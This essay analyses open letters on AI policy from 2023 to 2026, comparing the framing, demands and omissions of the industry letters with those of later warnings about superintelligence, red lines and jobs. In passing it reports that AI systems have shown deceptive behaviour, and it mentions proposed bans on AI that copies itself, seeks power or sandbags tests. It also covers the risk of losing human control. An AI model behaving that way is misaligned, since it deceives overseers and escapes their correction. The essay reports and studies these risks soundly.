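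The British government was preparing to host the first global summit on AI safety that autumn, and BCS wanted to counter both warning letters before then. BCS considered a pause unrealistic and thought it would help bad actors.

The signatories deny the danger unconditionally but promise the benefits only if people make good decisions. They don't say what bad decisions would lead to, why the results could not include a catastrophe, or which of the three premises in Häggström's argument they reject. Rashik Parmar, the head of BCS, said that AI would grow up as a "trusted co-pilot" rather than like the Terminator, which is a prediction, not an argument. He wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI, which would suit BCS because it certifies computing professionals.

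BCS is closer to the warning letters on regulation, though, than the headline of its letter suggests. It supports rules on how people use AI rather than on the technology itself, and its signatories asked for adequately funded regulators.

On 4 March 2024, SV Angel, the investment firm of venture capitalist Ron Conway, released a letter that asked for less. It had more than 300 signatories at release and later 701. They included OpenAI and Salesforce (Davalos, 2024), as well as Google, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI's chief executive had signed the extinction statement nine months earlier.

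SV Angel's *Build AI for a Better Future* calls on everyone to "build, broadly deploy, and use AI to improve people's lives". It looks forward to AI tutors, translation tools, medical diagnosis, faster research and everyday assistants. It refers to danger only once, when it says people have a "collective responsibility" to "maximize AI's benefits and mitigate the risks". Because everyone shares that responsibility, it is hard to hold anyone to it. The letter names no risk, law or regulator, and it sets its signatories no target that anyone could check later. VentureBeat found it "short on specificity and context", and TechTarget's *Open letter promising better AI for the future lacks action* made the same complaint.

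The SV Angel letter's most substantive claim is its expectation that AI's impact will resemble that of the printing press, the combustion engine, electricity and the internet. The extinction statement had put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither document defends its comparison. The combustion engine is an awkward example for a letter that asks nothing of government, because governments have spent a century limiting the engine's harms through driving licences, vehicle safety standards and emission limits.

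### Openness

Meta released Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download, on the same day that BCS published its letter. Meta (2023) also published a three-sentence statement of support with about a hundred signatories. They included Conway, Marc Andreessen, academics from Berkeley to Kinshasa, and the artificial intelligence minister of the United Arab Emirates. The signatories back "an open innovation approach to AI", which they say gives everyone a stake in development and brings "visibility, scrutiny and trust". They mention no risk and make no request. The statement is closer to a product endorsement than to a petition, and OpenUK (2023), a British body for open technology, used it that way when it welcomed Llama 2 on the day of release.

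The signatories also say that opening the models "will let everyone benefit". This was not quite true, because the licence restricted large competitors. Robison (2023), in *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, reported that companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. The signatories support opening "today's" models, which leaves them free to oppose the release of stronger ones.

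Meta had commercial reasons to release AI models openly. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the view of several scholars that large firms use open source to shape industry standards, profit from users' improvements and extend their influence. It quotes a leaked Google memo urging the company to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us". Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in 2023 that the approach "benefits us as it does many others". A company can profit from a practice that also benefits the public, so this motive doesn't settle whether openness makes AI safer.

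Mozilla did argue that it does. It published its statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British summit opened, and 1,821 people eventually signed. They included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist; Joy Buolamwini, known for research on racial bias in face recognition; and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan.

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* accepts that malicious people can abuse open models, but argues that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. It calls the idea that only "tight and proprietary control" can prevent society-wide harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It also warns that rushing into the "wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition.

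The wording of Mozilla's letter is close to that of the warning letters. The extinction statement asks for mitigation to be "a global priority", and Mozilla's letter says that openness "needs to be a global priority". The pause letter warned of an "out-of-control race" between labs, while Mozilla's letter calls for "a race to AI safety". The borrowing was probably deliberate. Officials had come to respond to the word "safety", and Mozilla's signatories used it to argue for a different remedy, openness.

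The signatories ask for investment in open source and open science, to help independent researchers study AI's harms, help regulators monitor large systems, and make it easier for new developers to enter the market. They don't say who should invest or what the right kind of regulation would be. Two of them, Mozilla Foundation president Mark Surman and Camille François of Columbia University, were more specific a week later. In *A Third Way on AI*, they call for tougher competition policy and rules that hold companies accountable for harm, and they object to licensing large models because they expect it to entrench the biggest firms. The letter was shorter and had to suit people with, in its own words, "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released".

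Other critics of the summit asked governments for more regulation. In the *Post-Summit civil society communique* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023), dated 1 November, campaigners and researchers who attended urged governments to regulate well-established harms instead of concentrating on frontier models. By March 2024, the argument for openness had shifted to a possible rule. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, told the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" before regulating the publication of open models. The dispute returned in the open-weights letter of 2026.

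### Competitiveness

The European letters concern particular laws, so their requests are easier to identify. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Members had added duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products. On 30 June more than 150 executives objected in an open letter. *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* (Shin, 2023) lists the heads of Renault and Siemens among them.

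The executives say in their *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* that the draft AI Act would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". They argue that it would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of their use, with "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks", and predict that companies would move abroad and investors would withdraw as a result. They ask lawmakers to limit the Act to broad principles and let a body of experts apply them in dialogue with business. They also want binding rules shared with the United States.

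The executives say it would be wrong to fix detailed rules "in a context where we know very little about the real risks". The pause letter's organisers also believed that little was known, but concluded that labs should stop until they knew more. The two groups agree on the facts but disagree about whether developers should have to wait or the public should have to accept the risk in the meantime.

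The next European letter is about privacy law. In June 2024 Meta postponed its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to. On 19 September Meta responded with a letter signed by executives and researchers, including the heads of Spotify, SAP and Ericsson. Ericsson's *Open letter* (2024) states that Meta coordinated the letter. *Meta, Ericsson, and many others sign open letter to EU* (Bicheno, 2024) reports that it ran as an advertisement in the *Financial Times*.

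*Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* complains that regulators' interventions have created "huge uncertainty about what kinds of data" companies may use for training. It calls for quick, clear and consistent decisions that allow companies to train on European data. Without them, it says, Europe will miss out on open models, on multimodal models, which handle images and speech as well as text, and on hundreds of billions of euros. It presents the choice as either harmonised rules or continuing to "reject progress".

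Meta itself controlled part of the loss they predict. In July 2024 the company had said that it would withhold its coming multimodal models from the EU because the rules were unpredictable. But Meyer (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Europe needs more consistent AI regulation*, reports that Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who has fought Meta in court for years, agreed with their complaint about inconsistency.

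The "stop the clock" letter is the most specific of the seven. The EU AI Champions Initiative, which the American venture capital firm General Catalyst leads, published it on 3 July 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025) reports that 44 chief executives backed it, including those of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral. They asked the European Commission to delay the AI Act's main duties by two years. The delay would cover the duties on developers of general-purpose models, due to begin in August 2025, and the duties for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants, due to begin in August 2026.

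The signatories said the EU's rules had become "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex". A code of practice meant to help model developers comply was still unpublished a month before the duties began. Poland had already formally proposed a delay to other governments on 6 June, and Sifted reports that dozens of startups and investors had asked for one that same month. The Commission refused the day after the letter, telling reporters that "there is no stop the clock", according to IAPP.

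### The letters side by side

| Letter | What is the problem? | Who or what caused it? | What should be done? | Who should do it? | Why now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives on the AI Act, June 2023 | Europe falls behind in generative AI | The Parliament's draft law | Broad principles, applied by an expert body | EU lawmakers | The technology will decide which regions matter |
| BCS, July 2023 | Bad decisions could forfeit AI's benefits | No answer | Professional standards, a code of conduct, funded regulation | British government and industry | No answer |
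| Support for Meta, July 2023 | No answer | No answer | Open innovation | No answer | Llama release |
| Mozilla, October 2023 | Harm from AI, and closed control of it | Proprietary control and rushed regulation | Investment in open approaches | No answer | "Critical juncture" in AI governance |
| SV Angel, March 2024 | No answer | No answer | Build and use AI | Everyone | AI is still early |
| Meta-led letter, September 2024 | Europe misses open and multimodal models | Inconsistent privacy decisions | Clear decisions that allow training on European data | EU policymakers and regulators | Choice will shape Europe for decades |
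| "Stop the clock", July 2025 | Europe's AI ambitions at risk | Unclear, overlapping rules | Two-year delay to main duties | European Commission | Duties begin in August 2025 |

Only the European letters both name a culprit and are addressed to someone who could grant the request. They also have the shortest and least varied lists of signatories, apart from the statement supporting Meta. The BCS and Mozilla letters each drew well over a thousand signatories but are much vaguer. The same trade-off between precision and breadth of support separates the pause letter from the extinction statement. The trade-off is only part of the explanation, because companies facing a legal deadline have a specific request to make and a professional body may not.

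### Three ways to answer a warning

The signatories of these letters respond to warnings about AI in three ways. They deny the danger, accept it but blame something else, or change the subject to growth and national position.

Of the seven organisers, only BCS put an outright denial in the text of a letter. Andreessen, writing alone, goes further in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. He argues that slowing AI down "will cost lives", and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. By this argument, the people who issue warnings are the source of the danger. The claim depends on how many lives AI would save and how soon, and he estimates neither.

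Mozilla's signatories accept the danger and blame concentrated control, while the European executives of June 2023 accept that generative AI needs "proper regulation" and blame a badly designed law. These arguments are harder for the warning side to answer because they appeal to the same worries. The fear that a few companies will have too much power, for example, appears in both the pause letter and Mozilla's statement. Many of Mozilla's signatories wanted regulation themselves, so their quarrel with the warning letters was a frame dispute. For signatories who wanted to keep government away from open models, the same statement worked as counterframing.

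Mozilla's letter shows that open and closed technologies can both be abused, but not that they are abused equally. Openness helps most when a developer can repair a fault that outsiders find. Software projects do this all the time, but a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Still, Surman and François had grounds for fearing that talk of extinction would lead to limits on open models, because in May 2023 the Future of Life Institute had recommended restrictions on publishing the most powerful ones.

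The Meta-led letter and the "stop the clock" letter compare Europe with America and China, and neither disputes the warnings about AI. That comparison leaves out the harm an AI system might do to someone. The Meta-led letter never mentions a danger from AI. The "stop the clock" letter uses the word "risk" only to describe Europe's ambitions as "at risk" and in the legal term "high-risk".

American industry and politicians also made the national version of this argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that company representatives often appealed to competition and hostility between countries. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, suggested that AI built on American values could guard against the spread of the Chinese system. People who warn about AI also make the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes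 the leadership of Anthropic, whose head signed the extinction statement, as saying that a pause in the United States would "hand over its power" to adversaries. The article criticises this framing for encouraging acceleration rather than regulation.

Opponents of climate policy had used similar arguments. McCright and Dunlap (2000), in *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, studied what prominent American conservative think tanks published online between 1990 and 1997 and found three main counter-claims: the evidence for global warming was weak, warming would bring substantial benefits, and action against it would do more harm than good. In the campaign to delay the AI Act, Helzer and Torres (2025) used the last argument almost word for word, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce that the Act "risks doing more harm than good".

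The parallel with climate scepticism is limited. Some think tanks claimed that a warmer planet would be good for us, but nobody in the AI letters says that about the feared catastrophe. Climate sceptics were also disputing a growing scientific consensus, whereas leading AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction.

### What the benefit letters leave out

By the end of May 2023, other statements had already raised liability, enforceable duties, the people who bear the losses, and severe risks, so leaving out any of these counts as an exclusion for all seven letters. An omission is weaker evidence for the statement supporting Meta, which is three sentences long, than for the European letters, which had room for several paragraphs about the law.

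The pause letter includes liability for harm caused by AI as one of its seven measures. Of the benefit letters, only the executives' letter of June 2023 mentions liability, and only as a cost to companies. No group of signatories says who should pay when an AI system injures somebody.

The same executives say the most about enforceable duties. They write that a duty of care in developing models, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release "must be enforced". But in the next paragraph they call writing the regulation of generative AI into law bureaucratic and ineffective, and they don't explain what a regulator would enforce if the law contained only principles. BCS's signatories ask for regulation without saying what it should require. SV Angel and the supporters of Meta don't ask for any. The "stop the clock" signatories describe "regulatory guardrails" as one of Europe's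 advantages, but ask for more time before the guardrails apply to them. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* notes that they never dispute the Act's principles.

The letters almost entirely omit the people who stand to lose. SV Angel's letter praises translation tools without mentioning translators, who were among the first to see AI take over part of their work. The Meta-led letter presents Europeans only as future beneficiaries, although Meta's plan to train models on their posts had stalled over their right to refuse. The chief executives who wanted to delay the EU's AI rules mention the large and small firms that a delay would help, but not the job applicants or borrowers whom the high-risk rules protect. Campaigners noticed these omissions at once. In EDRi's *Open letter* (2025), dated 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations opposed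 any delay, and EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, defended the "hard-won legal protections for people" in the EU's rules.

The later letters leave out severe risks. The Mozilla statement mentions harm on the scale of society, and the BCS letter denies such risks. The SV Angel letter mentions only unspecified risks, and the two later European letters mention none. This omission matters most in the "stop the clock" letter, whose signatories wanted to postpone, among other duties, the requirement that developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act's preamble lists help with chemical or biological weapons and loss of human control among those risks. The signatories may have thought these dangers remote, or may have cared only about the rules for their own industries, but either way they asked for the delay without weighing what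 it would leave uncovered.

### The signatories' defence

One answer the industry's defenders give to such criticism is that existing law already deals with the harms, so new law should be narrow. None of the seven letters makes this argument outright. The Meta-led letter comes closest, because its signatories accept the EU's privacy law and ask regulators only to interpret it consistently. A lawyer at the firm Pinsent Masons read it similarly, saying that it did not challenge the protection of proprietary data or intellectual property.

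Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, made the argument more clearly in the Senate hearings, where she asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI instead of the technology. BCS takes the same position. This approach works well for a hiring tool that rejects women, because discrimination law already applies to the employer. It works less well when nobody can foresee the use, as with a general-purpose model that a stranger downloads and adapts, and it does nothing about dangers that arise before anyone uses a model. Even supporters of openness doubted that current law was enough. Surman and François pointed out that the United States still had no comprehensive privacy law.

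The other answer is that broad or vague rules hurt small firms most. A company with five employees pays for the same legal advice as one with fifty thousand, but from far less revenue. A witness at the Senate hearings warned that new law should not stop innovation by smaller companies, open-source projects and researchers. Over 30 heads of European startups called the AI Act a "rushed ticking time bomb" in summer 2025. Helzer and Torres wrote in June 2025 that the Act's compliance demands were "already penalizing developers and small businesses".

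The concern is reasonable, but that evidence for it is thin. When Helzer and Torres wrote, only the Act's bans on a few practices and a duty to train staff had taken effect, so most of the cost they described must have been preparation for later duties. The Act also sets lower maximum fines for small firms. The companies that invoked small businesses in July 2025 were mostly not small themselves. The signatories included TotalEnergies, BNP Paribas and Lufthansa, and they asked for the same two-year pause for everyone.

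The complaint about vagueness also fits poorly with the executives' 2023 request that the law state broad principles, which experts could adapt as the technology changed. Two years later, companies complained that they could not tell what the law required. Some companies signed both letters, including Siemens Energy and the French software maker Dassault Systèmes. Flexible rules are by nature less predictable than detailed ones, and a small firm without a legal department would probably find a page of principles harder to apply than a checklist.

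## How did the warning letters change after 2023?

Four prominent warning letters appeared within ten months. Campaigners for stricter limits published the first less than three months after European chief executives asked for a delay to the AI Act. Only one of the four mentions extinction. Together they raise children's safety, human rights, civil liberties and the future of the family, none of which appears in the two letters of 2023.

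*Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, a 1986 article by Snow, Rochford and colleagues, describes four ways campaigners bring their account of a problem closer to the views of people they hope to recruit. Two of them fit the AI letters. In frame extension, campaigners adopt other people's concerns. In frame bridging, they link unconnected groups that have compatible views on an issue. Benford and Snow give the example of West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, who won over peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups in the late 1980s. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied that campaign, proposed that a frame covering more problems can reach more groups, as long as people see a plausible connection between the problems.

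The Future of Life Institute began to broaden its warnings about seven months after the pause letter. In October 2023 it and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a letter proposing three US policies to address "both present harms and emerging threats". With this wording, the institute responded to critics who had accused it of ignoring the damage AI was already doing. In February 2024 it joined The Elders, a group of former national leaders, in a letter that listed ungoverned AI alongside the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

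### From a pause to a prohibition

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. Its organisers define a red line as a ban on a use or behaviour of AI too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The signatories want governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026 and to have "robust enforcement mechanisms" working by then.

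Like the pause letter, they warn that people could lose control of AI, but they appeal directly to governments instead of asking the labs to act first. They accuse nobody, and they drop the pause letter's references to an "out-of-control race" between labs and to "unelected tech leaders". The signatories want the new rules to build on promises that companies have already made. They set no threshold like "more powerful than GPT-4", so nothing in the text would stop a particular training run.

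The organisers' list of dangers is a clear case of frame extension. It includes the loss of human control, which signatories of the 2023 letters would have recognised, but also the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and "systematic human rights violations". The organisers also had evidence that campaigners lacked in 2023. They write that some advanced systems "have already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior", and cite experiments from 2024 and 2025. According to Benford and Snow, a frame gains credibility when campaigners can point to events that seem to confirm it.

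The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until most scientists agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The demand is stricter than the pause because it has no end date, but milder because companies could keep training models far stronger than GPT-4 as long as these fell short of superintelligence. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, a blog post by a supporter, places the statement between the two 2023 texts because it is more prescriptive than the extinction statement but doesn't call for an immediate pause.

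The institute's 2025 statement shares the extinction statement's aim of creating "common knowledge", this time of how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence". Like the pause letter, it puts the burden of proof on developers, but it drops the letter's seven governance measures, outside auditors and shared safety protocols. The 2023 signatories objected to letting tech leaders decide, without explaining who should decide instead. The 2025 statement adds a condition about the public, under which even a superintelligence that scientists considered safe would stay illegal until the public wanted it.

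The preamble opens with the "unprecedented health and prosperity" that AI tools may bring before turning to superintelligence. Separating the two lets someone who wants AI for medicine sign without contradiction, and it answers a common charge in the benefit letters, that people who warn about AI would throw away its gains. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), presents the demand as an alternative to slowing AI development. The preamble lists concerns about economic obsolescence, the loss of freedoms, civil liberties and dignity, and national security, and ends with "even potential human extinction", which had been the whole message in May 2023.

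### Jobs, children and human control

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the longest of the four texts and the best example of frame bridging. According to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, the coalition wrote it at several workshops, ratified it at a meeting in New Orleans and published it on 4 March. The coalition includes the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation; the American Federation of Teachers; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; the Congress of Christian Leaders; the conservative Institute for Family Studies; and Progressive Democrats of America.

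Many of these groups already had their own complaints about AI. Unions feared for jobs, churches and family groups for human relationships, parents for their children, and AI safety researchers for human control. The drafters connected these complaints with one phrase, a "race to replace", in which companies replace humans first "as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions" and then in most jobs and decisions. "Race" and "replace" both come from the 2023 pause letter, which warned of a race between labs and of nonhuman minds that might "replace us". That letter described a future threat to humanity, while the 2026 drafters describe harm already being done to people such as actors and lonely teenagers.

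The 33 principles include some of the most concrete demands in the four texts. Chatbots must be tested before release, "like drugs", for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts, and powerful systems must have an off-switch. Developers must be liable for defects, and executives should face criminal penalties if they are responsible for catastrophic harm or for prohibited products aimed at children. Nobody may use AI as a "liability shield", and AI systems must never become legal persons.

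AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work must carry a clear label, as Gebru and colleagues had demanded in their reply to the pause letter. Another six principles deal with concentrated power, which the pause letter barely covered.

Campaigners may also plan from the start to extend a narrow rule. TechCrunch's *A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen* reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute sees child safety as the most promising way to win mandatory testing before release, which lawmakers could later extend to wider dangers. A regulator that already checks chatbots for harm to teenagers would have staff and legal powers that it could also use to check whether a model can help make weapons. The same rule serves parents and safety researchers, which gives the groups in the coalition a practical reason to work together. The alliance may not last, since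 parents who win their rule have no particular reason to campaign for the next one.

The declaration repeats the prohibition on superintelligence with one small change. In October 2025, the condition for lifting it was a consensus that development "will be done" safely. In March 2026, this became "can be done" safely. The later condition is easier to meet, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists while doubting that a hurried company would use it. The drafters may not have intended the difference.

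The declaration does not use the word "extinction" or mention discrimination by AI systems. Critics had raised discrimination since before the pause letter, so its omission counts as an exclusion by the test used for the earlier letters. The drafters may have avoided it because Americans on the left and right disagree about what counts as bias in a machine, but that is a guess.

Jobs are prominent in the preamble but much less so in the principles. One principle is that the benefits of AI should be shared, and another is that decisions about its role in work need democratic support. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute published a supplementary statement on the same day. It supported "the spirit" of the principles and added what it thought was missing: stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection, a say for workers in research and development, and defence of their civil rights. It also warned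 against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

### The economists' warning

Four economists, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, organised the fourth letter, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), released on 13 July. Economists had played little part in organising the earlier letters. In three short paragraphs, the signatories say that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They mention large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards as possible results. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the subject and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

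The economists devote their statement to the last of the seven measures in the 2023 pause letter, which was for institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption AI would cause. They leave out the race between labs, the loss of control and the idea of stopping anything. They give potential gains about as much space as potential losses, which makes the statement similar to the benefit letters. It is still a warning, because the signatories treat the danger as a reason for governments to act now.

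In the press release, Korinek argued for urgency because steam, electricity and computers left societies decades to adapt, while AI may leave a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Some early evidence of disruption comes from a dashboard covering 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations, which Brynjolfsson built with the payroll company ADP (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*). It shows employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI shrinking by more than 4% a year, while the labour market as a whole looks calm.

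The finding depends on which jobs count as exposed to AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they disagree most about the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. Measures based on what AI could do in a job show more exposure than measures based on what workers use it for. These disagreements support the statement's call for research better than its forecast of upheaval.

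### What the coalitions left unsaid

Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the economists' broad support to their decision to keep the text "tight and vague". Economists disagreed about AI's effect on jobs. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes a report on a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, taken a month earlier, in which eight expected AI to make no net difference to the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. Brynjolfsson had said that he was puzzled by many of the productivity projections of Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT who doubts the larger claims for AI. Acemoglu signed anyway. All of them could accept a text in which AI "may" become more powerful and "could" displace workers.

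The 2025 red-lines campaign does not specify any red lines. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* points out that many of the campaign's signatories had signed a more specific statement in 2024, which called for bans on AI systems that copy themselves without human help, seek power, carry out cyberattacks on their own, or "sandbag" (deliberately do badly on tests). In their answers to common questions, the organisers of the 2025 call give examples of possible lines, including AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and weapons that kill without meaningful human control. But they say the campaign endorses no specific line and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. Governments that use surveillance or are developing such weapons would probably have objected to a fixed list.

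Signatories of the superintelligence statement disagree about what it calls for. One, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His reading is hard to reconcile with the statement's use of the word "prohibition", but it fits the conditions the statement sets for lifting that prohibition.

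After the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute wrote in its FAQs that not all signatories agreed with the letter completely and "that's OK". Three years later, it put that allowance in the text of its *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which says that signatories "agree with the spirit" of the principles. The Project Liberty Institute, one of the organisations listed with the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), signed the declaration with the reservation that some provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration".

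| Statement | Actor addressed | Action | Deadline | Test of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines, September 2025 | Governments | International agreement on red lines, with enforcement | End of 2026 | A working agreement exists, whatever its lines |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody named | Prohibition on developing superintelligence | None | None, only two conditions for lifting it |
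| Pro-Human declaration, March 2026 | Mostly AI companies | 33 principles | None | Fairly clear for labels, testing and off-switches, vague for many others |
| We Must Act Now, July 2026 | Economists, policymakers, technology leaders | Study AI's economics and build institutions | "Now" | None |

The pause letter specified an addressee, an action, a start date and a minimum duration. None of its successors specifies all four. The red-lines call comes closest, but governments could meet its deadline with a weak agreement prohibiting only things that nobody intended to do.

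Vagueness can also make a letter less persuasive. *What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars, 2016) found that protesters shared a campaign's view more closely when it blamed a specific person or organisation than when it blamed a general actor or an intangible cause. They also shared views framed around everyday life more closely than abstract or technical ones. On both counts, the Pro-Human declaration, which blames companies and talks about children, should move people more than the economists' statement, which blames nobody. But Ketelaars studied people who took part in protests, and a text that appeals to them might put off Nobel laureates.

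### Is superintelligence too vague or too distant to prohibit?

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. Other critics objected that the proposal lacked detail. Dean Ball, a former senior adviser on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued that any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign".

The statement's preamble defines the AI it covers as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but others described it differently on the same day. The institute's press release refers to AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which would cover a system that still failed at many. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, wrote of a system that could outperform the whole of humanity, which is a much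 higher bar than outperforming each person separately.

A better definition wouldn't settle the matter, because a regulator would have to act before anyone had built superintelligence. Ball objected mainly to the clause that keeps the ban in place until development is safe. He could not see how existing research would proceed under it, and said he would have stayed silent if the text had simply said never to build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

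Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that rules on child labour are much easier to carry out. Ball has the stronger argument on enforcement, since an inspector can see a child in a factory but has no comparable way to recognise a research project that will end in superintelligence. Tegmark's point about the order of events holds, because campaigners usually win agreement on a principle before lawmakers write the definitions.

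The blogger Scott Alexander made the more general defence, arguing that a statement of values shows people how many others share them and that specific plans can follow. He also asked why the policy Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reports that one side pointed to the difficulty of a moratorium, while the other said that consensus helps motivate detailed proposals.

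Another objection is that superintelligence may be far off. Nolan noted in October 2025 that experts disagreed about when, or whether, it would arrive. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* contrasted the statement with the view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that large language models were heading for a technical dead end. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* argues that if superintelligence is many years away, a ban on it costs companies almost nothing in the meantime, so people who think it distant have little reason to oppose one. This argument holds only if regulators apply the ban narrowly. If they apply it broadly, it would stop research that might lead to superintelligence long before anyone came near it.

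Ball also doubts the danger itself. He argues in an essay that AI safety campaigners wrongly assume a superintelligence could do anything. *What if superintelligence is just weak?* replies that a system could defeat humanity without being all-powerful, as long as it was better than its opponents. That is a fair answer to the claim about omnipotence, but how much better the system would have to be is an open question.

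### Would a prohibition favour China?

A ban that only one country obeyed would leave the others free to go ahead, and Americans who make this argument usually have China in mind. Anthropic's leadership had already used this argument against a pause. In Ball's version, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes possible unless there is global coordination, but that coordination would require an international body with so much power over computing and research that it would be dangerous as well. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and described the text as a "Stop AI" letter.

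The statement mentions no country, so its signatories have not asked the United States to stop alone. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, argued that neither the United States nor China "wins" by building something it cannot control. He pointed out that Xi Jinping had personally asked for his last meeting with President Biden to include an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. This shows that the two governments can agree about AI. But neither gave up much by keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, while superintelligence is something companies in both countries want.

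The organisers of the red-lines call cite arms treaties as precedents. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is a weak precedent because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. The Chemical Weapons Convention supports their case better. It created a body that has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The organisers suggest a similar body for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

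In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) tried to work out what a treaty against superintelligence would require, drawing on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants AI development halted. Scher proposed an international body to monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research, and acknowledged that compliance would be hard to verify. The proposal supports Ball's claim that a serious version would reach far beyond superintelligence. It doesn't show that such a body would have unchecked power, which would depend on its charter and on who could overrule it.

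Senior Chinese scientists and institutions such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed the red-lines call, which suggests that some influential people in China would welcome limits. But their support doesn't necessarily help the warnings. Transformer reports that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had criticised international efforts on AI partly because Chinese companies had influenced them, and officials who hold that view would see Chinese signatures as a reason for suspicion.

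### Must a warning come with a policy?

The economist John Cochrane responded to "We Must Act Now" with "You must be kidding." He objected to asking policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and said he was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. His comparison is only half right, because the US Congress ordered inspections of steamboat boilers in 1838 after a series of fatal explosions, though it did not try to direct what engineers invented.

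Acemoglu replied that AI needs redirecting because the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, amounts to "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". His reply indicates which way to steer AI, but not which policy to use. A tax on automation, a research subsidy and a stronger union might all serve his purpose, and the signatories do not choose between them.

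*A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, a Substack post published just after the statement, finds the text unobjectionable but worries about how politicians will read it. The post predicts that they will overlook the caveats and the call to "understand", and take away only an urge to do something. American politicians had already proposed a moratorium on data centres and a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. The post also cites the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which was meant to protect consumers but, according to the post, increased market concentration. European lawmakers spent four years on that law, so haste is unlikely to be the reason, and the GDPR is better evidence that careful regulators can misjudge side effects.

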